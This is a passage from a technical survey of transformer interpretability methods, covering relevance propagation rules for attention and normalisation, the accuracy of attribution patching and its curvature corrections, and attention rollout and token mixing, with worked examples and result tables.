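The γ-rule makes the trade-off adjustable. It equals the basic rule at γ = 0 and approaches the z⁺-rule as γ grows. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) recommend it for vision transformers, where gradients are noisy, and the ε-rule for language models, where they saw no visible noise. On ViT-B/16, they compared the curves produced by removing the most relevant parts of the image first and the least relevant parts first. The gap between the curves grew from 2.53 to 6.06 when they switched an earlier transformer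 version of LRP from the ε-rule to the γ-rule. Damping negative contributions therefore helped a great deal, although too much damping leads to the rank-one limit. Users have to tune γ for each model and dataset, and should check that the map still changes with the class.

### Rules for the parts of a transformer

LRP's original rules don't cover attention or normalisation. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) identifies two places in a transformer where gradient times input stops conserving relevance.

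The first is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of its inputs and divides by their standard deviation. The relevance that reaches its inputs adds up to

Σ R(inputs) = ε / (Var + ε) · Σ R(outputs)

where Var is the variance of the inputs and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, only a millionth of the total remains. Doubling all the inputs leaves the output almost unchanged, so the individual scores cancel. The second place is attention, where a token affects the output both through its value vector and by changing the attention weights. The gradient adds up both effects, and the total is generally no longer the relevance that came in.

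Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the normalisation scale as constants during the backward pass. Attention and normalisation then become linear, so LRP's basic rule applies. In code, this means stopping the gradient at those two quantities and running gradient times input. Later papers call the method CP-LRP. AttnLRP, introduced by Achtibat and colleagues, also holds the normalisation scale constant but passes relevance through the attention weights.

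| Operation | CP-LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Basic rule | ε-rule, or γ-rule in vision transformers |
| Activation function, such as GELU | Gradient times input | All relevance passes to the input |
| Attention weights times values | All to the values | Half to the values, half to the weights |
| Attention softmax | Nothing passes | Gradient times input for this step |
| Normalisation | Scale constant | Scale constant |

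Both methods ignore any effect that an activation has by changing the normalisation scale. Bias terms in linear layers also absorb some relevance, so the token scores don't add up exactly to the logit. CP-LRP conserves relevance in attention, but it gives queries and keys a score of zero, so it misses the effect of a token that matters only because it directs a head's attention to another token.

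AttnLRP can score queries and keys, but it loses relevance in the softmax. Suppose a head has two attention scores, 2 and 0, and the first attention weight, 0.881, has all the relevance, 1 unit. The rule passes 2 × (1 − 0.881) = 0.24 back to the first score and nothing to the second. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the missing 0.76 to a bias term, since the softmax returns nonzero weights even when every score is zero. If the first score is 6 instead of 2, the rule passes back only 0.015. The softmax rule is a local gradient, so it has the same saturation problem as other gradient methods.

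Many recent language models also multiply two signals inside each MLP. For this multiplication, *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) lists a half-rule that gives each factor half the relevance, much as GIM halves the gradient.

The rank-one theorem doesn't apply to either transformer method when linear layers use the ε-rule. Attention weights are never negative, but the value and output matrices around them have entries of both signs. Rules can also satisfy conservation locally while missing part of the model. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) points out that existing transformer rules leave out positional encoding, which represents where each token is in the text, and so lose the relevance associated with position.

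### How accurate the scores are for input tokens

Ali and colleagues tested their two changes separately and together, and most of the benefit came from holding the normalisation scale constant. They started from an empty text, added tokens in order of relevance, and averaged the probability of the correct class along the way, so a higher score is better. On film reviews from the SST-2 dataset, gradient times input scored 0.847. Holding the attention weights constant raised this to 0.855, holding the normalisation scale constant raised it to 0.907, and doing both raised it to 0.908. On longer reviews from IMDb, the attention change alone lowered the score from 0.920 to 0.911.

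Achtibat and colleagues found that passing relevance through attention weights also helped. On Wikipedia text with LLaMA 2-7B, the gap between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first was 10.93 for AttnLRP, 7.85 for CP-LRP and 0.18 for gradient times input. In question answering with Mixtral 8x7B, which routes tokens to different MLPs, the top-ranked token was inside the correct answer 96% of the time for AttnLRP and 50% for CP-LRP. With Flan-T5-XL, which has a more conventional design, the rates were closer, at 94% and 91%.

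Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) obtained less uniform results in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. They explained why a model preferred the singular or plural form of a verb, starting from the difference between the two forms' logits. Because a verb must agree with its subject, they took the subject as the correct answer. The table shows how often one of the two highest-scoring tokens was part of the subject. ALTI-Logit, another method that divides up the logit, also holds attention weights and normalisation scales constant, but doesn't trace relevance back through the MLPs.

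| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |
| CP-LRP rules | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Plain gradient | 0.775 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

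AttnLRP was clearly best on Llama, but on GPT-2 it was worse than both methods that hold attention weights constant. Arras and colleagues, who belong to the group that developed LRP, could not explain the difference, so a result on one model family is a poor guide to which rule to use on another. The test also counts any attribution outside the subject as a mistake, although a model may use other words to choose the verb.

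Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, tested a related method on Llama-3.1-8B. It carries the target token's output vector backward through a linearised copy of the network and uses AttnLRP's softmax step, so its scores don't add up to the logit either. They blanked out either the top-ranked tokens or all the others and combined the two results into one score. On factual prompts, their method scored 28.1, the last layer's attention weights 19.6, integrated gradients 14.6 and gradient times input 8.7. The baselines did not include LRP, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new method improves on AttnLRP.

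AttnLRP splits relevance equally between the factors of a product, so its scores also depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network multiplies the first two numbers first, AttnLRP assigns them 6 each and assigns 12 to the third. If the network multiplies the last two first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Both networks compute the same function, and setting any of the numbers to zero removes the whole 24. In a small attention model without a softmax, changing the order of multiplication left the output unchanged, but the two sets of AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

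You et al. then compared attributions on BERT with the effect of removing one token at a time. The average correlation on SST was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP, but on IMDb it was nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. The ranking also depended on the measure. When they removed many tokens in order of relevance, AttnLRP separated important from unimportant tokens slightly better on SST, scoring 0.83 against 0.79 for CP-LRP. Removing single tokens can miss the importance of words whose content appears elsewhere in the sentence, so neither measure shows conclusively which method is right.

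On SST, switching AttnLRP to the CP-LRP rule in one layer at a time improved the correlation with single-token removal most around layers 6 and 10 of BERT's 12 layers. In earlier layers, AttnLRP's own rule could be better. This suggests mixing the two rules by depth, but the evidence comes from one model, and the results on GPT-2 and Llama give little reason to expect the same layers to matter in other models.

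## Estimating interventions from one gradient

Attribution patching estimates the effect of an intervention as ∇M · δ instead of running it, where ∇M is the gradient of the output measure M with respect to an activation and δ is the change in that activation. The estimate is exact if M is linear between the original and patched activations, and it gets worse the more M curves between them. How much M curves depends on the component, the layer and the size of the change.

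### Accurate for heads, poor for the residual stream

Nanda compared attribution patching with real patches on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The two agreed well for attention heads, including their queries, keys, values and attention weights, and for the output of every attention block and of every MLP except the first. They agreed poorly for the residual stream and the first MLP (MLP0).

Nanda's first explanation is the size of the change. Patching a head's output usually changes only a small part of the residual stream, whereas patching the stream itself replaces everything that earlier layers have written at that position. A large activation is also more likely to contain several features that interact. Suppose one vector contains two features, q and k, and the output is q · k. If a patch changes both from 0 to 1, the output rises by 1, but the gradient at the starting point is zero, so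 the estimated effect is zero. If k is already 1 and the patch changes only q, the gradient gives the correct answer.

Results from Zhang and Wang support this explanation. They patched about 2,500 sparse autoencoder features, one at a time, in the residual stream of GPT-2 small. The estimated effects correlated with the measured effects at 0.9999 in layer 5 and 0.9996 in layer 9. Estimates can therefore be very accurate for small patches to the residual stream, even though they are not for replacing the whole stream. The average absolute error was 14 times as large at layer 9 as at layer 5, which Zhang and Wang attribute to more features having large effects at layer 9.

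Nanda's second explanation is normalisation. Each normalisation step rescales the residual stream to a standard size, so only the stream's direction matters. A gradient estimate assigns no effect to a change along the current direction, and an effect proportional to the size of the change when it is at right angles to that direction. Both estimates are accurate for tiny changes but not for large ones.

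If a stream holds only two numbers, (3, 4), and the output is the first number divided by the vector's length, which is 5 here, then the output is 0.6 and its gradient with respect to the first number is 0.128.

| New vector | True change | Gradient estimate | Estimate with the length fixed at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2.7, 4) | −0.041 | −0.038 | −0.060 |
| (−3, 4) | −1.200 | −0.768 | −1.200 |

The gradient is nearly right for the small patch, but it underestimates the effect of the large one by a third. Nanda suggests treating the length as a constant, which gives the exact effect of the large patch because that patch leaves the vector's length unchanged. It makes the estimate for the small patch worse because that patch shortens the vector. In a real model with hundreds of dimensions, a small patch is usually almost at right angles to the stream and barely changes its length, so fixing the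 length should add less error.

Nanda expected patches to the residual stream to work almost perfectly near the last layer, where little of the network remains. They did not, and Nanda blames the final normalisation step.

The third explanation applies only to MLP0. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into logits. Nanda thinks MLP0 compensates for this by producing an extended embedding, which later layers use in place of the original. Zhang and Nanda also note that MLP0 has a strong influence on GPT-2's output regardless of the task. An embedding can take only about 50,000 values, one per token, so patching MLP0 replaces one of these values with another. There is little reason to expect the model to behave linearly between them.

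### Replacing the gradient with relevance rules

*RelP*, by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, extends the comparison to eight models. Their method, relevance patching, also multiplies δ by a coefficient from a single backward pass, but takes the coefficient from LRP's rules instead of the ordinary gradient. For GPT-2 and Pythia, the backward pass differs from the gradient by holding the normalisation scale constant and replacing the slope of each activation function with the ratio of its output to its input.

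The second change matters most where the slope is misleading. GPT-2's neurons use GELU, a smooth version of the ReLU, which multiplies its input z by the probability Φ(z) that a standard normal variable is below z. At z = −0.75, the slope is almost exactly zero. If a patch raises z to 0.75, the neuron's output rises by 0.75, but the gradient predicts a rise of only 0.001. The ratio of output to input at z = −0.75 is 0.227, so relevance patching predicts a rise of 0.34, which is less than half the true change but much closer than the gradient's prediction.

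Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of IOI prompts with the two names swapped. The table shows how closely attribution patching (AtP) and relevance patching (RelP) correlate with the results of real patches.

| Model | MLP, AtP | MLP, RelP | Attention, AtP | Attention, RelP | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
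| GPT-2 medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

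Relevance patching was better than attribution patching in every case except attention in GPT-2 small, where both methods did well. Attribution patching was usually reliable for attention outputs, but not in GPT-2 large or Qwen2-7B. Qwen2-7B was difficult for both methods, so relevance patching still needs checking on a new model.

A large error at one layer can make the correlation low even if a method is accurate at the others. Suppose real patches to five MLPs have effects of 10, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a method estimates 0, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Four of the five estimates are exact, but the correlation is −0.25. The correlation of 0.006 for MLPs in GPT-2 large could come largely from errors at MLP0, where Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' plots show that attribution patching is unreliable.

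Their plots show the same problem at MLP0 in Pythia-410M. Pythia models use separate matrices for embedding tokens and producing logits, so MLP0 does not have to compensate for a shared one. An MLP in the first layer may still act as an extended embedding, but a shared matrix cannot be the whole reason.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used relevance patching to find circuits of sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M. These circuits were about as faithful as those found with integrated gradients, which needed ten steps. But the result is not evidence about early layers, because the evaluation left out the first third of each circuit. It followed earlier work in doing so, since early components often respond to specific words that do not recur in the test prompts.

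### Removing normalisation from the model

If normalisation caused most of the error in the residual stream, attribution patching should improve in a model without normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports such a test on GPT-2 small. The researchers replaced the standard deviation in each normalisation step with a fixed average, one step at a time, and fine-tuned the model so that it could adapt. They fine-tuned a second copy by the same amount but kept its normalisation, to separate the effect of the removal from that of the extra training.

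They then patched the residual stream before every layer, using 480 IOI prompts. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors of attribution patching over all token positions and subtracted the total for the model without normalisation from the total for the control. A positive difference would mean that removing normalisation reduced the error. The average difference across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so there was no improvement.

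These results are strong evidence that normalisation is not the main cause of the residual-stream errors in GPT-2 small. Fine-tuning could have made other parts of the model more curved and so hidden a benefit, but the results for the original model and both copies were very similar. The test did not cover MLP0 or other models.

Relevance patching improved the estimates for the residual stream on the same model and task. One of its two changes is to hold the normalisation scale constant. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not test the two changes separately, so the other one, to the activation functions, may account for most of the gain. For scores on input tokens, Ali and colleagues found that the normalisation rule brought most of the benefit, so the main source of the gain may differ between tokens and components.

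### The error as curvature

A more general explanation is that the output measure does not change linearly with the activation. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for the connections between components and found a weak relationship, with an R² of 0.27. For the connection that stood out most, they plotted the output as they moved the activation gradually towards its corrupted value. The curve started steeply and then flattened, so the gradient at the start overestimated the effect.

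The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, and the paper concluded that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But the slope equals the correlation, here 0.52, times the ratio of the standard deviations of the actual and estimated effects. Those standard deviations must have been almost equal, so the low slope reflects scatter and not a uniform doubling.

Zhang and Wang make the role of curvature exact with a Taylor expansion, which writes the patched output in terms of derivatives at the starting activation a:

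M(a + δ) = M(a) + ∇M · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. Φ is everything that remains. Attribution patching keeps only the gradient term, so its error is

E = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

In the q · k example, ½ δᵀHδ is 1, which is the entire effect missing from the gradient estimate. In general, adding this second-order term to the estimate leaves an error of at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L bounds how fast the Hessian H changes along the patch.

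The Hessian of a 768-number activation in GPT-2 small has about 590,000 entries, but a researcher does not need to compute it. They can compute ∇M · δ, differentiate that number again to get the vector Hδ, and multiply by δ. On Pythia-410M, this took 2.8 times as long as attribution patching.

Zhang and Wang also turn the quadratic term into a reliability score by dividing it by the original estimate:

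R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M · δ|)

A score near 0 suggests that the estimate is accurate. A score near 1 means the missing term is about as large as the estimate and could cancel it. The table applies these formulas to M(a) = 1 − e^(−a), which levels off as a grows. Every patch starts from a = 0. The last column shows the estimate from dividing the patch into five equal steps and applying the second-order formula at the start of each.

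| Patch δ | True effect | Gradient estimate | Reliability score | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.393 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.393 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.628 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.839 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 4 | 2 | −4 | 0.856 |

Doubling the patch doubles the gradient estimate but quadruples the quadratic term, which the estimate omits, so the estimate is less reliable for large patches. For the largest patch, the one-step correction has the wrong sign and is worse than no correction.

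The reliability score misses the gradient's error when the curve is straight near the starting point but bends further along. In the earlier example of an attention head whose score gap moves from 0 to −6, the second derivative at the start is zero. The reliability score is therefore 0, although the gradient overestimates the change in attention weight by a factor of three.

Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. Its rank correlation with the true relative error was 0.48. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components and caught 89% of those with errors above 50%, but nearly two thirds of the flagged components were false alarms. The score is still good enough for deciding which components to check. In all models, it was much more accurate when Zhang and Wang left out the quarter of components with the smallest patches.

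### Whether the curvature is local

Some earlier corrections deal with the nonlinear function next to the patched component, such as the softmax that a query feeds. Zhang and Wang argue that most of the curvature lies elsewhere in the network. For neurons with input z and activation function f, they compared the local curvature f″(z) with the second derivative of the output measure with respect to z. Across three model families, the output measure's second derivative was 2 to 66 times as large as f″(z), and the correlation between them was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with f″(z) gave errors above 750%.

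The comparison understates the local contribution. By the chain rule,

d²M/dz² = f″(z) · ∂M/∂f + f′(z)² · ∂²M/∂f²

The first term comes from the neuron's own activation function, and the second comes from the layers above. Using f″(z) alone leaves out the factor ∂M/∂f, so measuring M in units ten times smaller would make the reported ratio ten times larger.

Patching the same kind of neuron before and after its activation function gives a better test. In Pythia-410M, attribution patching had a median error of 35.2% before the function and 4.3% after it. In Pythia-2.8B, the errors were 35.4% and 6.2%. Much of the error for neuron inputs therefore seems to come from the activation function immediately after them. Head outputs and the residual stream have no activation function of their own, so their errors may come from later in the network.

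### Errors by component and layer

The same measurements confirm Nanda's division between heads and the residual stream. The table shows median relative errors before and after the one-step correction.

| Component | Pythia-410M, before | Pythia-410M, after | GPT-2 small, before | GPT-2 small, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 4.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Neuron inputs | 35.2% | 11.7% | 32.8% | 12.1% |
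| Neuron outputs | 4.3% | 4.0% | – | – |
| Residual stream | 45.4% | 13.6% | 42.1% | 14.2% |

The median describes a typical head, and most heads matter little for any one task. Zhang and Wang therefore also measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of effects across all heads. By this measure, the error of attribution patching ranged from 7% to 69% across 14 combinations of model and task. Attribution patching can therefore be accurate for most heads but inaccurate for the few that a researcher cares about.

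Zhang and Wang plotted the reliability score by layer for the heads with the largest effects on IOI in Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers. The score peaked in layers 11 to 15, which contain the main IOI circuit. They report that attribution patching also made its largest errors there, so the errors did not simply grow towards the input. A head in layer 2 has more of the network above it than a head in layer 13, but the curvature of that network affects the estimate only if the patch moves activations along the curved part.

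Depth had a clearer effect on how fast the Hessian changes. In GPT-2 small, the median estimate of L fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last. In Gemma-2-2B, it stayed between about 0.0001 and 0.0009. L bounds the error that remains after the one-step correction, not the error of attribution patching. The correction is therefore riskiest in the first layer of GPT-2 small, but Gemma does not show the same pattern.

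An estimation error can leave an important head out of a circuit. On IOI in GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4 had the seventh-largest measured effect of all 144 heads, at 0.765. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a researcher who tested only the top 20 heads would have missed it. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold of 0.3. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404, still little more than half the measured effect, but enough to rank the head 12th. The corrected top 20 included all of the true top 20 heads, compared with 19 before the correction.

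### Correcting in one step or several

The table shows errors on the five most important heads for five of the 14 combinations. Integrated gradients used ten steps and moved one head at a time. GIM is the modified backward pass described earlier.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 54.7% |
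| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% | 41.4% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% | 34.1% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | – | 30.6% |

The one-step correction reduced the error in 13 of the 14 combinations but more than doubled it in the other, IOI in Pythia-410M. Zhang and Wang explain that the patches there are so large that the second-order formula overshoots, as it does for δ = 4 in the example above.

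Dividing the patch into K steps reduces the upper bound on the remaining error by a factor of K², because the gradient and Hessian are recalculated at each step. For the saturated attention head from earlier, whose weight falls by 0.995, the gradient predicts a fall of 0.03, the one-step correction 0.21 and the five-step correction 0.99.

The five-step correction and ten-step integrated gradients each take ten backward passes per head. Zhang and Wang found no significant difference between them on seven of nine tasks. On the other two, the correction was better by less than half a percentage point. Either method is reasonable for a small model.

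Neither method approached zero error on every task, although both should. If only one head moves along the path, the average gradient times δ converges to the exact effect of the patch as the number of steps grows. On IOI in Pythia-410M, however, integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. On factual prompts, no method brought the error for that model below 63%. Curvature along the path cannot easily explain errors that remain after so many steps. The estimates and the measured effects may differ in some other way, such as in the exact intervention used, but Zhang and Wang do not discuss this. Their results support the correction much more strongly for IOI and Greater-Than than for factual recall.

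The main advantage of the one-step correction in larger models is speed. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten-step integrated gradients would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt and about 25 GPU-days for one task. The one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 GPU-hours on the larger models. Zhang and Wang describe computing it for all heads together and then extracting each head's part of the result.

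Such a joint calculation also includes interactions between heads. With two heads, the first head's part of the joint product is δ₁ᵀH₁₁δ₁ + δ₁ᵀH₁₂δ₂, but the effect of patching that head alone depends only on the first term. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) reports that, in Qwen3-8B on IOI, the median ratio of the combined size of a head's interactions to its own curvature rose from 5.8 for a set of 32 heads to 77.2 for all 1,152. When using the shortcut on a large model, it is worth checking some of the corrected scores with real patches.

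GIM was less accurate than attribution patching on 12 of the 13 combinations where Zhang and Wang tested it. This is compatible with its good results in finding circuits, because GIM is designed to credit effects that appear only when several activations change together, while this test measures the effect of changing a single head. On a separate set of 20 prompts, GIM reduced the median error over all heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 2.6%, so its largest errors seem to fall on the most important heads.

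More accurate scores for single components also helped find circuits. On the benchmark that Edin and colleagues used for GIM, the multi-step correction did better than EAP-IG on both measures in five of six settings. The exception was IOI in Gemma-2-2B, where EAP-IG scored 3.29 on the first measure and the multi-step correction scored 2.15.

### Learning the errors from a few exact measurements

Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2026, corrects attribution patching without calculating curvature. On a single prompt, many components have errors of the same sign, so Guided-AP can use a few real patches to find a shift that improves all the other estimates.

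With a budget of 256 real patches per layer, the method works as follows:

1. Run attribution patching and sort the components by the size of their estimates.
2. Patch 64 components chosen evenly from the whole ranking, and record the error of each estimate.
3. Add the median of those errors to every estimate that has not been checked.
4. Spend the other 192 patches on the components with the largest estimates, and use the measured effects for all 256.

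For example, if five sampled errors are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0, the method adds 0.3 to the unchecked estimates. The average error is higher, at 0.64, because of the extreme value of 2.0.

The sample has to represent ordinary components. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the 256 largest estimates, the average error on IOI in Gemma-2-9B was 1.93 times what it was with no shift, compared with 0.83 times for the representative sample.

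The table compares the methods on MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 per layer. The error is the sum of absolute errors divided by the sum of absolute effects. Agreement means choosing the verb form that matches the subject. The second-order correction and integrated gradients adjusted only the 256 largest estimates.

| Method | IOI error | IOI seconds per layer | Agreement error | Agreement seconds per layer |
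|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.29 | 1.40% | 0.29 |
| Real patches for the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.61 | 0.91% | 1.67 |
| One-step correction | 1.32% | 18.69 | 1.03% | 18.76 |
| Five-step correction | 1.31% | 169.23 | 0.93% | 169.68 |
| Integrated gradients, eight steps | 1.31% | 147.10 | 0.92% | 146.10 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.69 | 0.72% | 1.64 |
| Real patches for every neuron | 0% | 125.24 | 0% | 69.23 |

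Guided-AP was the most accurate of the approximate methods because it also improved the thousands of estimates that the others left unchanged. Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than actually patching all 14,336, because patches run in large batches while each second derivative needs its own calculation. A second-order correction therefore makes little sense for this many small components.

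However, the errors were small to begin with. Guided-AP and patching the largest estimates both found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so Guided-AP helps little if someone only wants a shortlist. It is more useful when the sizes of many small effects matter. Its advantage held in larger models. In Qwen3-32B, its average errors were 14% to 18% lower than those from patching the largest estimates for the same running time.

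These tests covered three layers in each model, roughly a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up. They did not include the first layer, where attribution patching's best-known failure occurs.

A second version of Guided-AP corrects for the error that a component tends to repeat on prompts of the same kind. It measures some effects on 50 prompts, calculates each component's average error and adds that to the component's average estimate on new prompts. For attention heads on factual prompts, this reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, without real patches on the new prompts. The initial measurements were worthwhile only after about 500 to 2,700 prompts, so for shorter studies it was better to patch the largest estimates directly.

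On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure made the average estimates 52% less accurate. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimate was large, and its errors there may not be typical. Adding a correction c to an average whose true error is e helps only if c has the same sign as e and is less than twice as large. If e is 0.1 but the correction calculated from the selected prompts is 0.3, the error doubles. Measuring heads on randomly chosen prompts would avoid this bias but would use more patches on heads that hardly matter.

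## How attention mixes tokens across layers

A transformer keeps one vector for each token position at every layer. A score for a position can be read as a score for the word there at the input, but often not at later layers, because attention heads copy content from other tokens into each position's vector. Researchers call this token mixing. Receptive fields cause a similar problem in convolutional networks, but attention can connect any two positions in a single layer.

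Suppose a text has two tokens, with values 5 and 1. In layer 1, an attention head copies the first value into an empty slot at position 2, whose vector becomes (1, 5). The model then outputs the number in that slot. Attribution to the vectors after layer 1 gives position 2 a score of 5 and position 1 a score of 0. Both scores are accurate, since changing the vector at position 1 no longer affects the output. But attribution to the input gives 5 to the first token and 0 to the second, so anyone who read the layer 1 scores as scores for the input tokens would credit the wrong one.

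### Attention rollout

One way to estimate where the content at a position came from is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. It uses only the attention weights. For each layer, they average the weights over all heads to get a matrix A, in which the entry in row i and column j is the weight that position i gives to position j. The residual stream also carries each old vector forward, so they give it half the total, and then multiply the matrices of successive layers:

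Âₗ = 0.5 · Aₗ + 0.5 · I,  Rₗ = Âₗ · Âₗ₋₁ · … · Â₁

Row i of Rₗ estimates how much each input token contributes to position i after l layers.

With four tokens and uniform attention, every weight is 0.25. After one layer, the share of a position that comes from its own token is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, and after l layers it is 0.25 + 0.75 × (1/2)^l. The table also shows the result for a causal model, in which each position spreads its attention evenly over only itself and earlier positions. Most language models that generate text are causal.

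| Layers | Own share, full attention | Share of each other token | Last token's own share, causal | First token's share of the last position, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.219 | 0.244 | 0.379 |
| 6 | 0.262 | 0.246 | 0.060 | 0.670 |

With full attention, a token's share of its own position after six layers is close to the even share of 0.25, so all four positions hold nearly the same mixture. In the causal model, the first token dominates the last position even though no head gives it extra weight, because its content reaches the last position by the most routes. Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias. They developed rollout on models without a causal mask and recommend correcting for the positions each token can reach before applying rollout to models with one.

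They tested rollout on a six-layer model trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out one input token at a time, recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer, and compared these changes with the attention scores. The rank correlation for raw attention weights was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the sixth. For rollout, it rose steadily from 0.32 in the first layer to 0.71 in the sixth. Token mixing would produce this pattern, since a weight in the sixth layer applies to a vector that already combines many words. A variant called attention flow, in which a route can carry only as much as its smallest weight, reached 0.70 by the third layer.

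Correlations with input gradients were much weaker in a film-review classifier built on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. They were between 0.08 and 0.14 for raw weights, rollout and flow.

Attention weights also don't fully determine what a head does. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that if a text has more tokens than a head has dimensions, infinitely many sets of weights can give the same head output. BERT's heads have 64 dimensions, so for a text of 100 tokens, there are at least 35 independent ways to change a head's weights without changing its output. Rollout could give different scores for each. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention connects positions, not of the model's hidden vectors.

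### How much of the original word remains

Brunner and colleagues measured mixing in BERT-base, which has 12 layers, by trying to recover the original token from the vector at its position. They trained a linear map to turn the vector back into the token's embedding, then picked the closest token in the same sentence. This recovered the right token 93% of the time even at the last layer.

Next, they calculated the gradient of each position's vector with respect to every input embedding and took the size of each gradient as a share of the total. A position's own token had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the first three layers, a position's own token always contributed the most. By the sixth layer, another token contributed more at 18% of positions, and in the last two layers at about 30%.

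These results are compatible. The recovery test only required picking the original word from the tokens in its sentence, 58 on average, so a small but distinctive trace of the word was enough. The test shows that the word can still be identified from the vector, but the vector may affect the output because of other information it contains.

The context may also partly cancel the original word. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) split GPT-2 Medium's residual stream into the token's own embedding and everything the layers had added. The two parts had a cosine similarity of about −0.35, so the added part pointed partly against the embedding. Cosine similarity measures only direction, so this result doesn't show whether later layers lose access to the word.

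### Why attention weights overstate mixing

Rollout assumes that attention and the residual path contribute equally. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. The output of an attention block, including its residual connection and normalisation, can be written exactly as a sum of vectors, one from each input position, plus a constant. They added up the vectors from all other positions and compared the length of the result with the length of the vector from the position itself:

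mixing ratio = ‖context‖ / (‖context‖ + ‖own‖)

The table shows the average ratio for different ways of counting. The last two rows use the lengths of the actual vectors and include the residual path.

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights and value vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, half share for the residual path | 48.6% | 47.9% |
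| Actual vectors and residual path | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, with normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

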